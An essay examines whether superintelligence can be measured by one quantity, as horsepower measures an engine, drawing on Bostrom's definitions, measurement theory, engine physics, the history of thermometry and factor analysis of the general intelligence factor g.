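# Can superintelligence be defined by one quantity, as an engine's power is by horsepower?

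## The comparison with horsepower and what it claims

Superintelligence is the usual name for a mind far more capable than any human mind, and most people who discuss it mean an artificial one. Writers differ on what such a mind would have more of, and one of the simplest answers compares intelligence to horsepower. Horsepower is a single number for how much work an engine can do in a given time. It applies to a lawnmower and a lorry alike, and a buyer can use it to compare two cars without knowing how their engines work. On this view, intelligence is also a single quantity, which measures how much cognitive work a mind can do, and a superintelligence is a mind with a very large amount of it.

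If one quantity could define superintelligence, the word would no longer be vague, and people could in principle measure superintelligence. But the standard definitions do not mention any such quantity.

### What the standard definitions require

The oldest of these definitions comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). It calls a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*). Good required the machine to be better at every activity because designing machines is one of them, and he argued that a better designer would build even better machines. He did not picture people and computers as competing for a single score. In the same essay, he gave the machine the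 advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind include social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to an annual question from the website Edge, explained "intelligence" as a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-smarts. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*,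 defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and people now usually cite this version.

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom also excluded firms and the scientific community from superintelligence, although they can do things that no single person can. He did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A horsepower figure for minds would presumably give total cognitive output, and by that measure the scientific community easily beats any individual. It still fails Bostrom's definition because he compares performance field by field.

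A *task* is a piece of work that can be scored, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers in under a minute. A *domain* is a family of related tasks, such as arithmetic. A *profile* is the list of a mind's scores on separate tasks before anyone combines them. The psychologist Earl Hunt (1995) thought people should picture an intelligence test as a mental track meet rather than a yardstick. A test usually has ten or twelve subtests, and a person's result is a list of scores, one for each subtest, just as a decathlete has a result for each of ten events.

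Comparing two minds' profiles does not always show which is ahead. One mind *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose three minds each do two tasks marked out of ten, and A scores 9 and 4, B scores 6 and 7, and C scores 3 and 3. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other. This is a *partial order* because some pairs cannot be ranked, whereas a *total order* ranks every pair, as when a teacher lines up a class by height. The essayist Scott Alexander gives an everyday example in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Mike Tyson beats Alexander's grandmother at free weights, boxing, wrestling and grip, so anyone can call Tyson stronger without a theory of strength. Between Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, one might win the boxing match and the other lift more, and then "who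 is stronger?" has no objective answer. Alexander treats Einstein and a toddler like the first pair, and Einstein and Beethoven like the second.

Good's definition requires dominance over every human by a wide margin, and Bostrom's requires something close to that. Neither requires that all minds can be ranked from least to most intelligent, and Bostrom's gives no ranking among superintelligences. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, sets out the three forms he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom expects each form to be especially good at different tasks, though any of them could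 eventually build the others. All three might meet his definition even if nobody could say which was the most intelligent.

His wording has its own measurement problems. Applying "greatly" requires a measure of size within each domain. Applying "virtually all" requires a way to count domains, and it is not obvious whether chess is one domain or part of a larger one, board games. Because the definition allows exceptions, A can also exceed B, and B exceed C, without A exceeding C. Suppose the rule is nine domains in ten. A can exceed B in nine and B can exceed C in nine, while A exceeds C in only eight, which fails the rule. This matters little when the only question is whether a machine has surpassed humans, but it would spoil any attempt to use the definition to rank minds.

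It is still easy to move from the definition to talking about a quantity. *Superintelligence* itself refers to machine intellects with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board", a phrase that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes. "Enough" usually describes things that come in amounts, such as fuel or money.

### Who has used the comparison

The comparison seems to have no agreed origin, and people have used it in quite different ways. A similar idea appeared early in the psychology of mental tests. The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, which he named *g*, underlies performance on all such tests, and Spearman (1927), *The Abilities of Man*, includes a chapter on the "hypothesis of mental energy". A review of the book, also headed *The Abilities of Man*, describes the mind in this hypothesis as a series of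 separate engines, one for each specific ability, all driven by a single source of energy. A person's general intelligence is the sum total of that energy. Spearman's energy is therefore an input to the engines, whereas horsepower measures an engine's output.

Edward de Bono (1982), who coined the term "lateral thinking", compared intelligence to horsepower in *De Bono's Thinking Course*. The 1994 reissue reads: "Intelligence is like the horse power of a car." He made the comparison to play down horsepower. For him, thinking is the skill of the driver, and the car's performance depends on the driver. Someone with a powerful car and poor skills wastes the power and may endanger others, while someone with a weaker car can make up for it by driving well. He had in mind what he called the intelligence trap, in which a clever person takes up a view, defends it ably, and so sees less and less need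 to look for alternatives. De Bono (1985) repeated the analogy of the car and driver without the word horsepower. Management Issues' *Why intelligence does not equal better thinking* repeats the horsepower version and adds a guess that this horsepower may depend on how fast signals travel along the brain's neurones.

De Bono's version of the comparison fits superintelligence badly. If intelligence is only potential, a mind could have an enormous amount of it and still think poorly. Such a mind would not meet Bostrom's definition, which is about performance.

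By Alexander's account, sophisticated AI researchers in the 2000s and 2010s criticised belief in "intelligence" as belief in a mystical substance that could do anything. To them, it was like thinking that a car consists of "horsepower", and that anyone who crammed enough of it under the bonnet could forget about pistons, spark plugs and catalytic converters. Alexander sides with the believers because of what larger models with more training data later did.

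The taylor.town essay *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon* playfully proposes the crow as a unit of intelligence to show how far anyone is from having such a unit. It grants that intelligence sometimes looks like "cognitive horsepower", since some people and machines seem more capable all round. But there are also cases like AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, and Kim Peek, an American savant with a prodigious memory, whose brilliance did not carry over to other things. Institutions that want to buy cognitive horsepower, if there is such a thing, pay for proxies such as headcount, years of experience, processing power, test scores and reputation. The essay remarks that IQ demonstrates intelligence the way horse races demonstrate horsepower. That comparison seems about right, because a race shows which horse was faster that day but doesn't provide a unit of power.

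### Three readings

Between them, these writers make or attack at least three different claims, and much of the disagreement over "intelligence" comes from confusing those claims.

On the functional reading, "intelligence", like "horsepower", describes the work done, not the mechanism that does it. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* takes this view, arguing that people mostly care whether an AI can do the job. It identifies intelligence with performance that an outsider can measure, whether that performance comes from consciousness, brute-force calculation or anything else. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* reaches the same view through the example of engines, which have little in common inside.

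The scalar reading: *one number can order all minds by intelligence.*

On the causal reading, having more of one ingredient makes a mind better at nearly everything. Spearman's mental energy is the clearest example, and the guess about the speed of neurones is another.

The functional reading can be true while the scalar reading is false. Economics from the Top Down's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2020) accepts the first and rejects the second. It defines intelligence functionally and very broadly, as computation, so even catching a ball counts, because a computer would have to calculate the trajectory. But it denies that anyone can measure general intelligence, and it argues this by replacing "intelligence" with "performance". If a friend reported a top score on a "general performance test", we would naturally ask what he performed, such as a painting, some maths, a piece of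 music or a video game. Somebody picked the tasks and added up the marks, and other tasks would have given a different total.

This is a fair worry about A and B in the example above, whose profiles cross, but not about A and C, because one dominates the other. A dominant mind scores higher on every weighted average with positive weights on those tasks. The choice of weights can therefore change the ranking only when neither mind dominates. How often that happens among real minds is an empirical question that swapping words cannot settle.

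The scalar reading can be true while the causal reading is false. The decathlon points table puts all decathletes in a total order (ties aside), but the points are not something in an athlete's body that makes him perform well. The same is true of horsepower and of the economist Robin Hanson's definition of intelligence as an average over mental abilities. Engineers can rank engines by horsepower, but it is not an ingredient they can add to an engine. Raising it takes larger cylinders, more air or higher revs, and what works on one engine may be useless on another. The sceptics in Alexander's story were therefore right about cars, and anyone who takes the comparison literally should drop the causal reading, for which Spearman's energy, or simply fuel, would be a better image.

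A common cause does not guarantee a total order either. Alexander points out that testosterone promotes growth in all muscles, which is one reason people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. This causal account of strength is probably true, but it does not determine whether Tyson or Schwarzenegger is stronger.

The causal reading also requires evidence that the functional reading does not. The psychologist Arthur Jensen (1994), who spent much of his career on *g*, recalled the chemists who explained fire by a substance called phlogiston. They could do little more than point to the manifestations of fire, which the theory was supposed to explain. Chemists abandoned phlogiston after others explained combustion as rapid oxidation. The explanation "It does well at everything because it is so intelligent" has the same weakness until someone can identify the ingredient separately from the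 good results.

### What kind of number

Someone who accepts the scalar reading still has to decide how much the number means. Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal* scale. They show that first is ahead of second but not by how much, and any other labels that kept the order would work as well. The crow essay has a mock ordinal scale, 1 crow < 1 gump < 1 joe < 1 wile < 1 oz < 1 hal, in which a joe is an average person, a wile is Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and an oz is superhuman.

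On an *interval* scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Any reading x can be replaced with ax + b, where a is positive, without losing information. On a *ratio* scale, zero means none of the quantity and only the unit is a convention, so x can be replaced only with ax. Power is measured on a ratio scale, so a 200-horsepower engine does twice as much work per minute as a 100-horsepower engine, whether power is given in horsepower, watts or any other unit.

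Taken seriously, the comparison implies that "twice as intelligent" means something, which is a much stronger claim than that minds can be ranked. Economics from the Top Down uses computing power to estimate a ratio of ability in chess. In 1967, the program Mac Hack VI beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus while evaluating about 16,000 positions per second. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and could evaluate 200 million per second. That is roughly 10,000 times the computing power, so perhaps Kasparov was 10,000 times better at chess than Dreyfus, though the essay expresses doubt that he was 10,000 times more intelligent.

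Positions per second form a ratio scale, but it measures the speed of computers rather than skill at chess. The two figures also come from different programs, and neither is the least computing power that would have been enough to win. Chess ratings form an interval scale, because only the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. The same difference in skill can therefore appear as a factor of 10,000 or as a number of rating points.

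It is easy to say what multiplying a mind's speed by ten would mean. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. It is not at all obvious how to multiply the *quality* of a mind by ten.

The essay on taylor.town asks how many joes it would take to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and lists common replies. Some people reject the comparison because intelligence has more than one dimension. Some think a joe could do what Wiles did but would need longer, so a hundred joes might finish in about the same time as Wiles. Others attribute the difference to memory, and suppose that a hundred joes could hold the proof in their heads between them. And some think an average person lacks a piece of mental machinery that Wiles has, in which case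 no reasonable number of joes would be enough. Engines do not raise this difficulty, because with suitable gearing two 100-horsepower engines can do the work of one 200-horsepower engine. If no number of joes can match a wile, a wile may still rank above a joe, but it cannot be measured in joes.

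## What horsepower measures, and what would have to be true of minds

James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to people who used horses, so he needed to tell them how many horses an engine would replace. He judged that a horse working a mill walked around a circle with a 12-foot radius 2.4 times a minute, pulling with a force of 180 pounds. Work is force multiplied by distance, so the horse did 180 × 2.4 × 2π × 12 foot-pounds of work a minute, or about 32,600. In 1783 Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton rounded this to 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, which is about 746 watts.

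Other engineers' estimates for a horse ran from about 23,000 to 44,000 foot-pounds per minute. A horse can produce nearly 15 horsepower for a few seconds but can sustain only about one. None of this affects how engines compare, because the size of the unit is a convention.

Power depends on force and speed together. An engine that lifts 330 pounds through 100 feet in a minute has a power of one horsepower, and so does an engine that lifts 3,300 pounds through 10 feet. For a rotating shaft, the force is *torque*, or turning force. A torque of one pound-foot (lb-ft) is a one-pound push at a distance of one foot from the centre. A point at that distance travels 2π feet in each revolution, which gives the formula:

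horsepower = torque × 2π × rpm / 33,000 = torque × rpm / 5252

In 1821, Gaspard de Prony invented a brake for measuring torque. The user wraps a belt around a drum on the engine's shaft, works out the torque from the friction shown on spring balances, and multiplies it by the speed of rotation to get the power. The brake works on any engine that turns a shaft, so horsepower fits the functional reading well.

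### Why gears make power one quantity

Suppose one engine produces 525 lb-ft of torque at 2,000 rpm and another produces 175 lb-ft at 6,000 rpm. The first turns its shaft harder and the second turns it faster, so neither is ahead on both measures. The formula gives both of them 200 horsepower. A sceptic could object that somebody chose to multiply the two numbers, and that adding them or giving torque more weight would have produced a different result.

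Gearing answers the sceptic's objection. A 3:1 reduction gear on the second engine makes the output shaft turn once for every three turns of the engine, with three times the torque. The output is then 525 lb-ft at 2,000 rpm, the same as the first engine's. A real car loses some power to friction, often 5 to 15 per cent between the engine and the wheels. The first engine could also be geared to match the second.

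Because energy is conserved, a gear that triples any engine's torque must cut its speed to a third. Gearing therefore leaves the product of torque and speed unchanged, though not their sum, so engineers don't have to decide how much torque is worth how much speed.

Intelligence would be like horsepower if minds could exchange ability at one task for ability at another, at the same rate for every mind. A mind strong in mathematics and weak in languages could then give up some mathematical ability to get better at languages. Two equally intelligent minds could reach the same mix of abilities through such exchanges, however different they looked at first.

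### What the figure leaves out

Even for engines, horsepower is a small part of what a buyer needs to know. Two 200-horsepower engines can differ greatly in fuel use, weight and reliability. The advertised figure is also usually the power at one speed. An engine that reaches it only near 6,000 rpm needs a gearbox with enough ratios to keep the engine near that speed.

A car's top speed also depends on its drag. At high speed, most of the engine's power goes into pushing air aside. Drag grows with the square of the speed, and power is force times speed, so the power required grows with the cube of the speed. Doubling the power therefore raises the top speed by about 26 per cent (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). If a car reaches 120 mph with 200 horsepower, it needs 400 to reach 151 mph and 1,600 to reach 240.

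Some jobs are impossible for a given machine or animal, however much power it has. As taylor.town observes, SpaceX's Starship rocket exceeds 100 million horsepower, but 100 million horses probably couldn't pull a sleigh into orbit. A microwave oven runs at roughly one horsepower but can't pull a plough.

Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance in each domain, which corresponds to a vehicle's top speed and load rather than its engine's power. Someone who knew a mind's cognitive horsepower would still need an equivalent of the drag equation for every domain to tell whether it was superintelligent. In some domains, doubling cognitive horsepower might barely improve performance.

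### Looking for the gearbox

Time is an obvious candidate for exchanging one cognitive ability for another, because anyone can spend an hour on either mathematics or translation. Suppose that in an hour Ann can solve nine problems or translate three pages, and Ben can solve four problems or translate six pages. Ann gives up three problems for each page she translates, and Ben gives up two-thirds of a problem. If a page is worth one problem, Ann's best hour is worth nine problems and Ben's is worth six. If a page is worth two problems, Ann's is still worth nine but Ben's is worth twelve. Both can exchange one kind of output for the other, but at different rates, so their ranking depends on how many problems a page is worth.

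Adding up the time of many minds causes a further problem. taylor.town borrows a formula from computing, Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, for how much N workers produce compared with one:

C = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α represents the time lost waiting for work that has to be done in sequence, and β the time lost to communication. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.001, 31 workers produce about as much as nine would without these delays, and 100 workers produce only about as much as six. Even without communication delays, 100 slow processors can't replace one that is 100 times as fast when each step needs the result of the last. The fast processor, however, can do the slow ones' work by taking their jobs in turn. Speed can therefore replace numbers more easily than the reverse, whereas a gear works equally well in both directions.

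Computation looks more promising, because the same computers can play chess and translate novels. In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, the AI researcher Togelius (2023) considered whether intelligence might be like computing speed, measured in instructions per second. He pointed out that the same number can mean different things on machines with different instruction sets, and that the measure seems inappropriate for brains.

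Computation is also an input, and in this respect is more like an engine's fuel than its power. Steam engineers once had trouble with a similar measure, "nominal horsepower", which they calculated from the area and speed of an engine's piston, assuming a steam pressure of 7 pounds per square inch. The formula understated the power of engines that used higher pressures. The power developed in the cylinders of HMS Dee was 1.36 times the ship's nominal horsepower, and for HMS Penelope it was 7.84 times. Counting operations per second would mislead in the same way whenever someone wrote a better program for the same computer.

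The computer scientist Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, compared GPT models to forklifts. He is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he would be stronger than her. He therefore treated strength as something that belongs to a whole system and that people can pool or divide between jobs. In his view, GPT models could supply intelligence in the same way. Their developers spent most of the computation on training them to continue a sequence, and people can phrase a great many problems as sequences to continue. The model provides the capacity to pursue goals set by its user, which could be a person or another AI. Barak thought that if many agents drew most of their intelligence from such models, a world of competing agents would be more likely than one with a single dominant agent.

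Barak's comparison separates capacity from the agent that uses it, much as horsepower is separate from the driver. This leaves some doubt about whether Bostrom's definition should apply to the intellect of the model or of the person and model together. Text also gives very different problems a common format, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one ability against another. One model could be better at proofs and another at sonnets, and the fact that both produce text would not help rank them. Barak starts from a premise that he thinks many people share, that more computing power or cognitive capacity leads to more intelligence, whatever intelligence is. This can be true even if there is no fixed rate for converting one ability into another.

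The last candidate is general learning ability. A mind that learns well can acquire whichever skill it needs through practice. taylor.town imagines arranging video games by "learning distance", so that two games are close together if learning one makes the other easier to learn. If these distances were the same for every player, differences in skill might depend only on how fast each player learned and what they had practised. Speed of learning could then be the single quantity.

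That is a large assumption when the players include both people and machines. A program that has memorised one racing track may gain nothing on the next, while a person would probably gain a lot. It is also uncertain how much people can improve with practice. Togelius suggests to his readers that Einstein was probably worse than they are at whatever they do best, and he leaves open whether practice would have changed that. Learning also differs from gearing because someone who learns French doesn't have to give up mathematics.

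I still expect learning to be the best of these candidates, because it could explain how a mind acquires so many different skills. But learning could serve as a gearbox only if a mind that learns one thing twice as fast as another mind learns everything twice as fast.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

Intelligence could fail the gearbox test and still be measurable. Physicists treat temperature as a quantity, even though mixing two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't make water at 80 degrees.

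Togelius doubts that intelligence is the same sort of thing as mass, which has a simple definition that does not refer to any particular organism or machine. People have proposed such definitions of intelligence, but he thinks they correspond poorly to what people usually mean by the word. He also points out that nobody can score an IQ of 500, however many questions they get right, because the tests measure rank and have an upper limit. He compares intelligence to funniness as well. People roughly agree that some jokes are funnier than others, and someone might give the funniest joke they have heard a 10, but it is hard to imagine a joke that deserves 100.

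The psychologist Joel Michell made a more general argument against his own discipline in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008). He argued that whether abilities and other psychological attributes are quantitative is an empirical question, and he knew of no research programme devoted to answering it. Psychometricians, who design and study mental tests, had assumed that these attributes are quantitative. He said he would withdraw the charge of pathology from any who admitted that they were assuming this.

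Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes showing that an attribute is quantitative from developing a procedure to estimate how much of it there is. Scientists have to do both. For engines, the physics of work and energy shows that power is quantitative, and Prony's brake measures it. Michell complains that psychologists developed procedures without first showing that the attributes they wanted to measure were quantitative.

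He blamed this partly on the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. On that definition, a test measures something as long as it has a scoring rule. Psychometricians also argued that test scores must form an interval scale because testers routinely rescale them with linear formulas. Michell thought this was backwards, because whether linear rescaling is appropriate depends on the structure of the attribute, which rescaling scores can't create.

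An attribute can have degrees without being a quantity if the steps between its degrees differ in kind. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, calls such an attribute a *heterogeneous order* and gives the security of prisons as a possible example. Suppose a second prison is more secure than the first because it has a higher wall, and a third has the same wall as the second but better guards. The prisons have a clear order, but there may be no answer to whether the wall or the guards added more security. Length is different, because a metre added to ten metres is the same as a metre added to a hundred.

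He found a similar idea in Alfred Binet, who constructed the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon. Binet wrote that the scale did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence but gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which for practical purposes was as good as a measure. Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined that phrase and wrote "meaning?"

Some psychometricians reply that they do test whether abilities are quantitative. In their *item response models*, the chance of a correct answer depends on two amounts, the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarises their argument that a model's passing empirical tests indirectly supports the hypothesis that the attribute is quantitative. Michell objects that test designers typically start with a pool of questions and discard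 those that fit the model badly, so with enough effort they could find questions to fit any model. This seems a strong objection to evidence from tests built that way, but it would not apply to a model that predicted results on questions that had not been selected for fit.

### The reply from the history of temperature

People could measure temperature long before they knew that it reflects the motion of molecules. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an Encyclopedia.com article, describes how Galileo measured temperature in 1592 using air that drew water up a tube as the air contracted. Daniel Fahrenheit invented the mercury thermometer about a century later.

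These early instruments gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, compares thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 and 100 at the ends of the scale, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, investigators needed to know the true temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer they could trust. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which thermometer was right until people chose a standard liquid by convention.

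Chang's answer is that scientists escaped the circle through repeated correction, a process he calls *epistemic iteration*. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, built crude instruments that mostly agreed with it, and then used those instruments to correct it. Better instruments allowed more precise tests of theories, and the improved theories helped scientists build still better instruments. In 1837, for example, Claude Pouillet investigated the temperature at which mercury freezes. According to NYU, an electrical thermometer that he had compared with an air thermometer gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. The two kinds of thermometer relied on largely unrelated effects, electric current and the expansion of alcohol, so their agreement was good evidence that they measured the same thing.

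Optimists about mental measurement hope that psychology is at an early stage of the same process. Stenner, Fisher, Stone and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Rasch Models*, compared reading tests with thermometers and argued that no attribute in the history of science started out as quantitative. Michell replies that success in measuring temperature doesn't show that everything that comes in degrees will turn out to be a quantity. He is right, but temperature does show that a quantity can look unpromising for a long time.

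Larroulet Philippi (2024), in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, examined whether Michell's argument could settle the matter. Michell treats an ability as just a collection of different capacities. Many psychometricians instead treat it as a hidden cause of performance, and a single cause can have very different effects. Larroulet Philippi adds that Michell's description wouldn't even put students in order, because if each of two students were stronger than the other in some capacities, neither would have more ability.

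Larroulet Philippi doesn't think this vindicates the optimists. They have to say what the hidden quantity would do precisely enough to be proved wrong, and he thinks most researchers in the human sciences have not done so. His example of doing this well is Charles Richter's 1935 work on earthquakes. Earlier scales had combined effects such as general panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground. Richter proposed that a single quantity, magnitude, determined how far a particular kind of seismometer swung, after allowing for distance and other factors. His proposal made two predictions that could have failed. Readings from different places should yield the same magnitude for the same earthquake, and the ratio between the recordings of any two earthquakes should be the same at every distance.

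The Lexile programme for measuring reading ability, which involved Stenner, comes close to this. It specifies a text's difficulty by sentence length and word rarity. Researchers can then check whether a reader gets the same ability score from easy texts as from hard ones. Larroulet Philippi considers this the right kind of test but does not claim that the programme has measured reading ability as a quantity.

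A similar test of intelligence would estimate a mind's intelligence separately from mathematics and from language, allow for differences in training, and check whether the two estimates agreed. To support a scale for all minds, the estimates would have to agree for machines as well as people. In the NYU comparison, the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers gave different gaps between temperatures but put them all in the same order. When two minds' profiles cross, one mind is ahead in mathematics and the other in language, so even the order depends on which subject is used. A single scale of intelligence therefore starts from a worse position than the temperature scale did.

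## The general factor in human mental tests

People who do better than others on a mathematics test usually do better on a language test too. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in school marks in 1904. According to *High-performing teams*, a pupil with high marks in botany would probably also have high marks in mathematics, music and languages, so Spearman could predict results in many subjects from a few. The case for a single quantity therefore looks much stronger when all the minds are human.

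Psychologists express this agreement as a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that one test's scores perfectly predict the other's, 0 means that they don't help predict the other's, and a negative correlation means that people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. Tests of mental ability nearly always correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. For example, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a post on the blog Human Varieties, the correlations between the 29 tests in the 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery ranged from 0.046 to 0.728.

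### How factor analysis finds g

Spearman supposed that every test score is the sum of the general factor *g*, a specific factor that matters only for that test, and random error. The specific factors are unrelated, so only *g* can make two tests correlate. A test's correlation with *g* is its *loading*. If Spearman was right, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. This prediction was bold because ten loadings would have to account for all 45 correlations among ten tests.

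The prediction held in Spearman's own data but failed in larger and more varied collections of tests. Two vocabulary tests, for example, can correlate more closely than their loadings on *g* predict. Psychologists responded by adding *group factors*, which affect only some of the tests. They now often find the group factors first and then extract *g* from the correlations between them.

Jensen gave a worked example in a chapter of the Novartis Foundation's *The Nature of Intelligence* (2000). It has nine tests in three groups, which could be verbal, quantitative and spatial. Two tests in the first group have loadings of 0.72 and 0.63 on *g*, and of 0.35 and 0.31 on their group factor. Their correlation is 0.72 × 0.63 + 0.35 × 0.31, or 0.56. A test in the second group has a loading of 0.56 on *g* and shares only *g* with the first of these tests, so their correlation is 0.72 × 0.56, or 0.40.

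The square of a test's loading is the share of its *variance* (the spread of its scores) that *g* accounts for. Across Jensen's nine tests, *g* accounted for an average of 25 per cent of the variance and the group factors for another 12 per cent. The remaining 63 per cent came from error and from abilities that only one test required.

Jensen put *g*'s share of the variance in real test batteries at about 30 to 60 per cent. Some published figures are higher because they leave out variance peculiar to a single test. The psychologist John Carroll found that *g* accounted for 59 per cent of the variance that the Woodcock-Johnson tests had in common. Counting this way would raise the 25 per cent in Jensen's example to 68.

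Carroll's work contributed to the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*, which *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes as the most accepted modern theory of cognitive intelligence. The model has three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which consists largely of what they have learned. Some proposed scores for artificial general intelligence use these broad abilities as headings.

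### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson published a model in which all mental tests correlate even though no general ability exists. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, uncorrelated abilities. Each of ten tests draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5.

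To find the first component, a statistician looks for the weighted sum of the ten scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible. The tests are all alike here, so they get equal weights. The component's share is then the average of one test's correlations with all ten tests, including its correlation of 1 with itself:

(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55

So the first component accounts for 55 per cent of the variance. A strict factor analysis, which excludes the variance specific to each test, would give 50 per cent. Either figure would be respectable for a real IQ test. Yet the chance that all ten tests use a given ability is only 1 in 1,024, so only about one of the thousand abilities is general.

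The first component would still be informative. A person's total on the ten tests would correlate at about 0.95 with the sum of all 1,000 abilities, so it would be a good measure of overall ability. The scalar reading could therefore hold fairly well in Thomson's imaginary population, but the causal reading would be false because there is no single ingredient.

Even so, ranking people by their totals would hide how often the tests rank them differently. If scores follow the usual bell curve and two people are picked at random, one beats the other on all ten tests in only 2 cases out of 11. In the other 9, each does better than the other on at least one test. This result depends on the correlations, not their cause, so it would be the same if a real general ability had produced them.

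### Shalizi's simulations and his cars

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) revived Thomson's argument with a computer simulation of 1,000 people, each with 2,766 independent abilities, who took 11 tests. Each test drew on between 1 and 500 abilities from a common pool, and on others that no other test used. All 11 tests shared only three abilities. In his first run, a single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and a standard check found no sign that more than one factor was needed. Over a thousand runs, the single factor accounted for an average of 29 per cent.

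He also pointed to a theorem about tables of positive numbers. It implies that when all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, one factor must account for more variance than any other, and every test must have a positive loading on it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this factor will be large, but when Shalizi filled tables with random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, the leading factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average. So someone who already knows that mental tests correlate positively learns little from hearing that they have a general factor.

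In an example he uses for teaching, Shalizi reduced ten measurements of many car models to two components, which together accounted for 83 per cent of the variance. The first correlated positively with price, engine size, number of passengers, length, wheelbase, weight, width, horsepower and turning radius, and negatively with fuel economy. It is in effect the size of the car. The second correlated with a high price, high horsepower and few passengers, so it separated sports cars from minivans.

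This result is a problem for the idea that *g* measures the mind as horsepower measures an engine. Cars have a general factor, but it isn't horsepower, which is one of the ten measurements and contributes to both components. Shalizi also found that the two components summarised the data well but could not explain why horsepower and fuel economy are related.

Jensen had used cars to make the opposite point in the Novartis Foundation volume. He suggested that human brains are all built on the same principles and differ in a few quantities that each affect many abilities. He compared them to cars, which all have internal combustion engines but differ in horsepower, top speed and fuel efficiency, though he admitted the comparison was crude. In Shalizi's car data, fuel economy and horsepower have opposite signs on the main component. A bigger engine improves some things a driver wants and worsens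 others, whereas the correlations between people's scores on mental tests are nearly all positive. That difference is a discovery about people that Shalizi's theorem doesn't explain.

### Whether psychologists built the correlations in

Shalizi thought that mental tests correlate because psychologists design them to, and that a new test would have no chance of being accepted as an intelligence test if it didn't correlate with the established ones.

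The blogger at Human Varieties answers with a history of researchers who tried to do without the general factor, *g*. In 1938, Louis Thurstone announced tests of seven independent abilities, and within a year Spearman and Hans Eysenck had found a general factor in his data. J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 160 abilities and reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, who vary less in ability than the public, which lowers correlations. When George Alliger corrected for this and similar problems in 1988, all the correlations were positive. Richard Woodcock regarded *g* as a statistical artefact when he revised the Woodcock-Johnson battery, but it appeared there too.

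Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is the most popular alternative to a general factor. His list includes musical, bodily-kinaesthetic and interpersonal intelligence, as well as the more familiar linguistic, logical and spatial abilities. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* notes that the theory remains disputed because little evidence supports it. Scores on tests of language, logic and spatial reasoning correlate positively, so at least those three abilities are not independent. The Human Varieties blogger objects that calling a dancer's skill "intelligence" only stretches the word. The blogger may be right, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a factor drawn from IQ tests would cover only part of what he meant.

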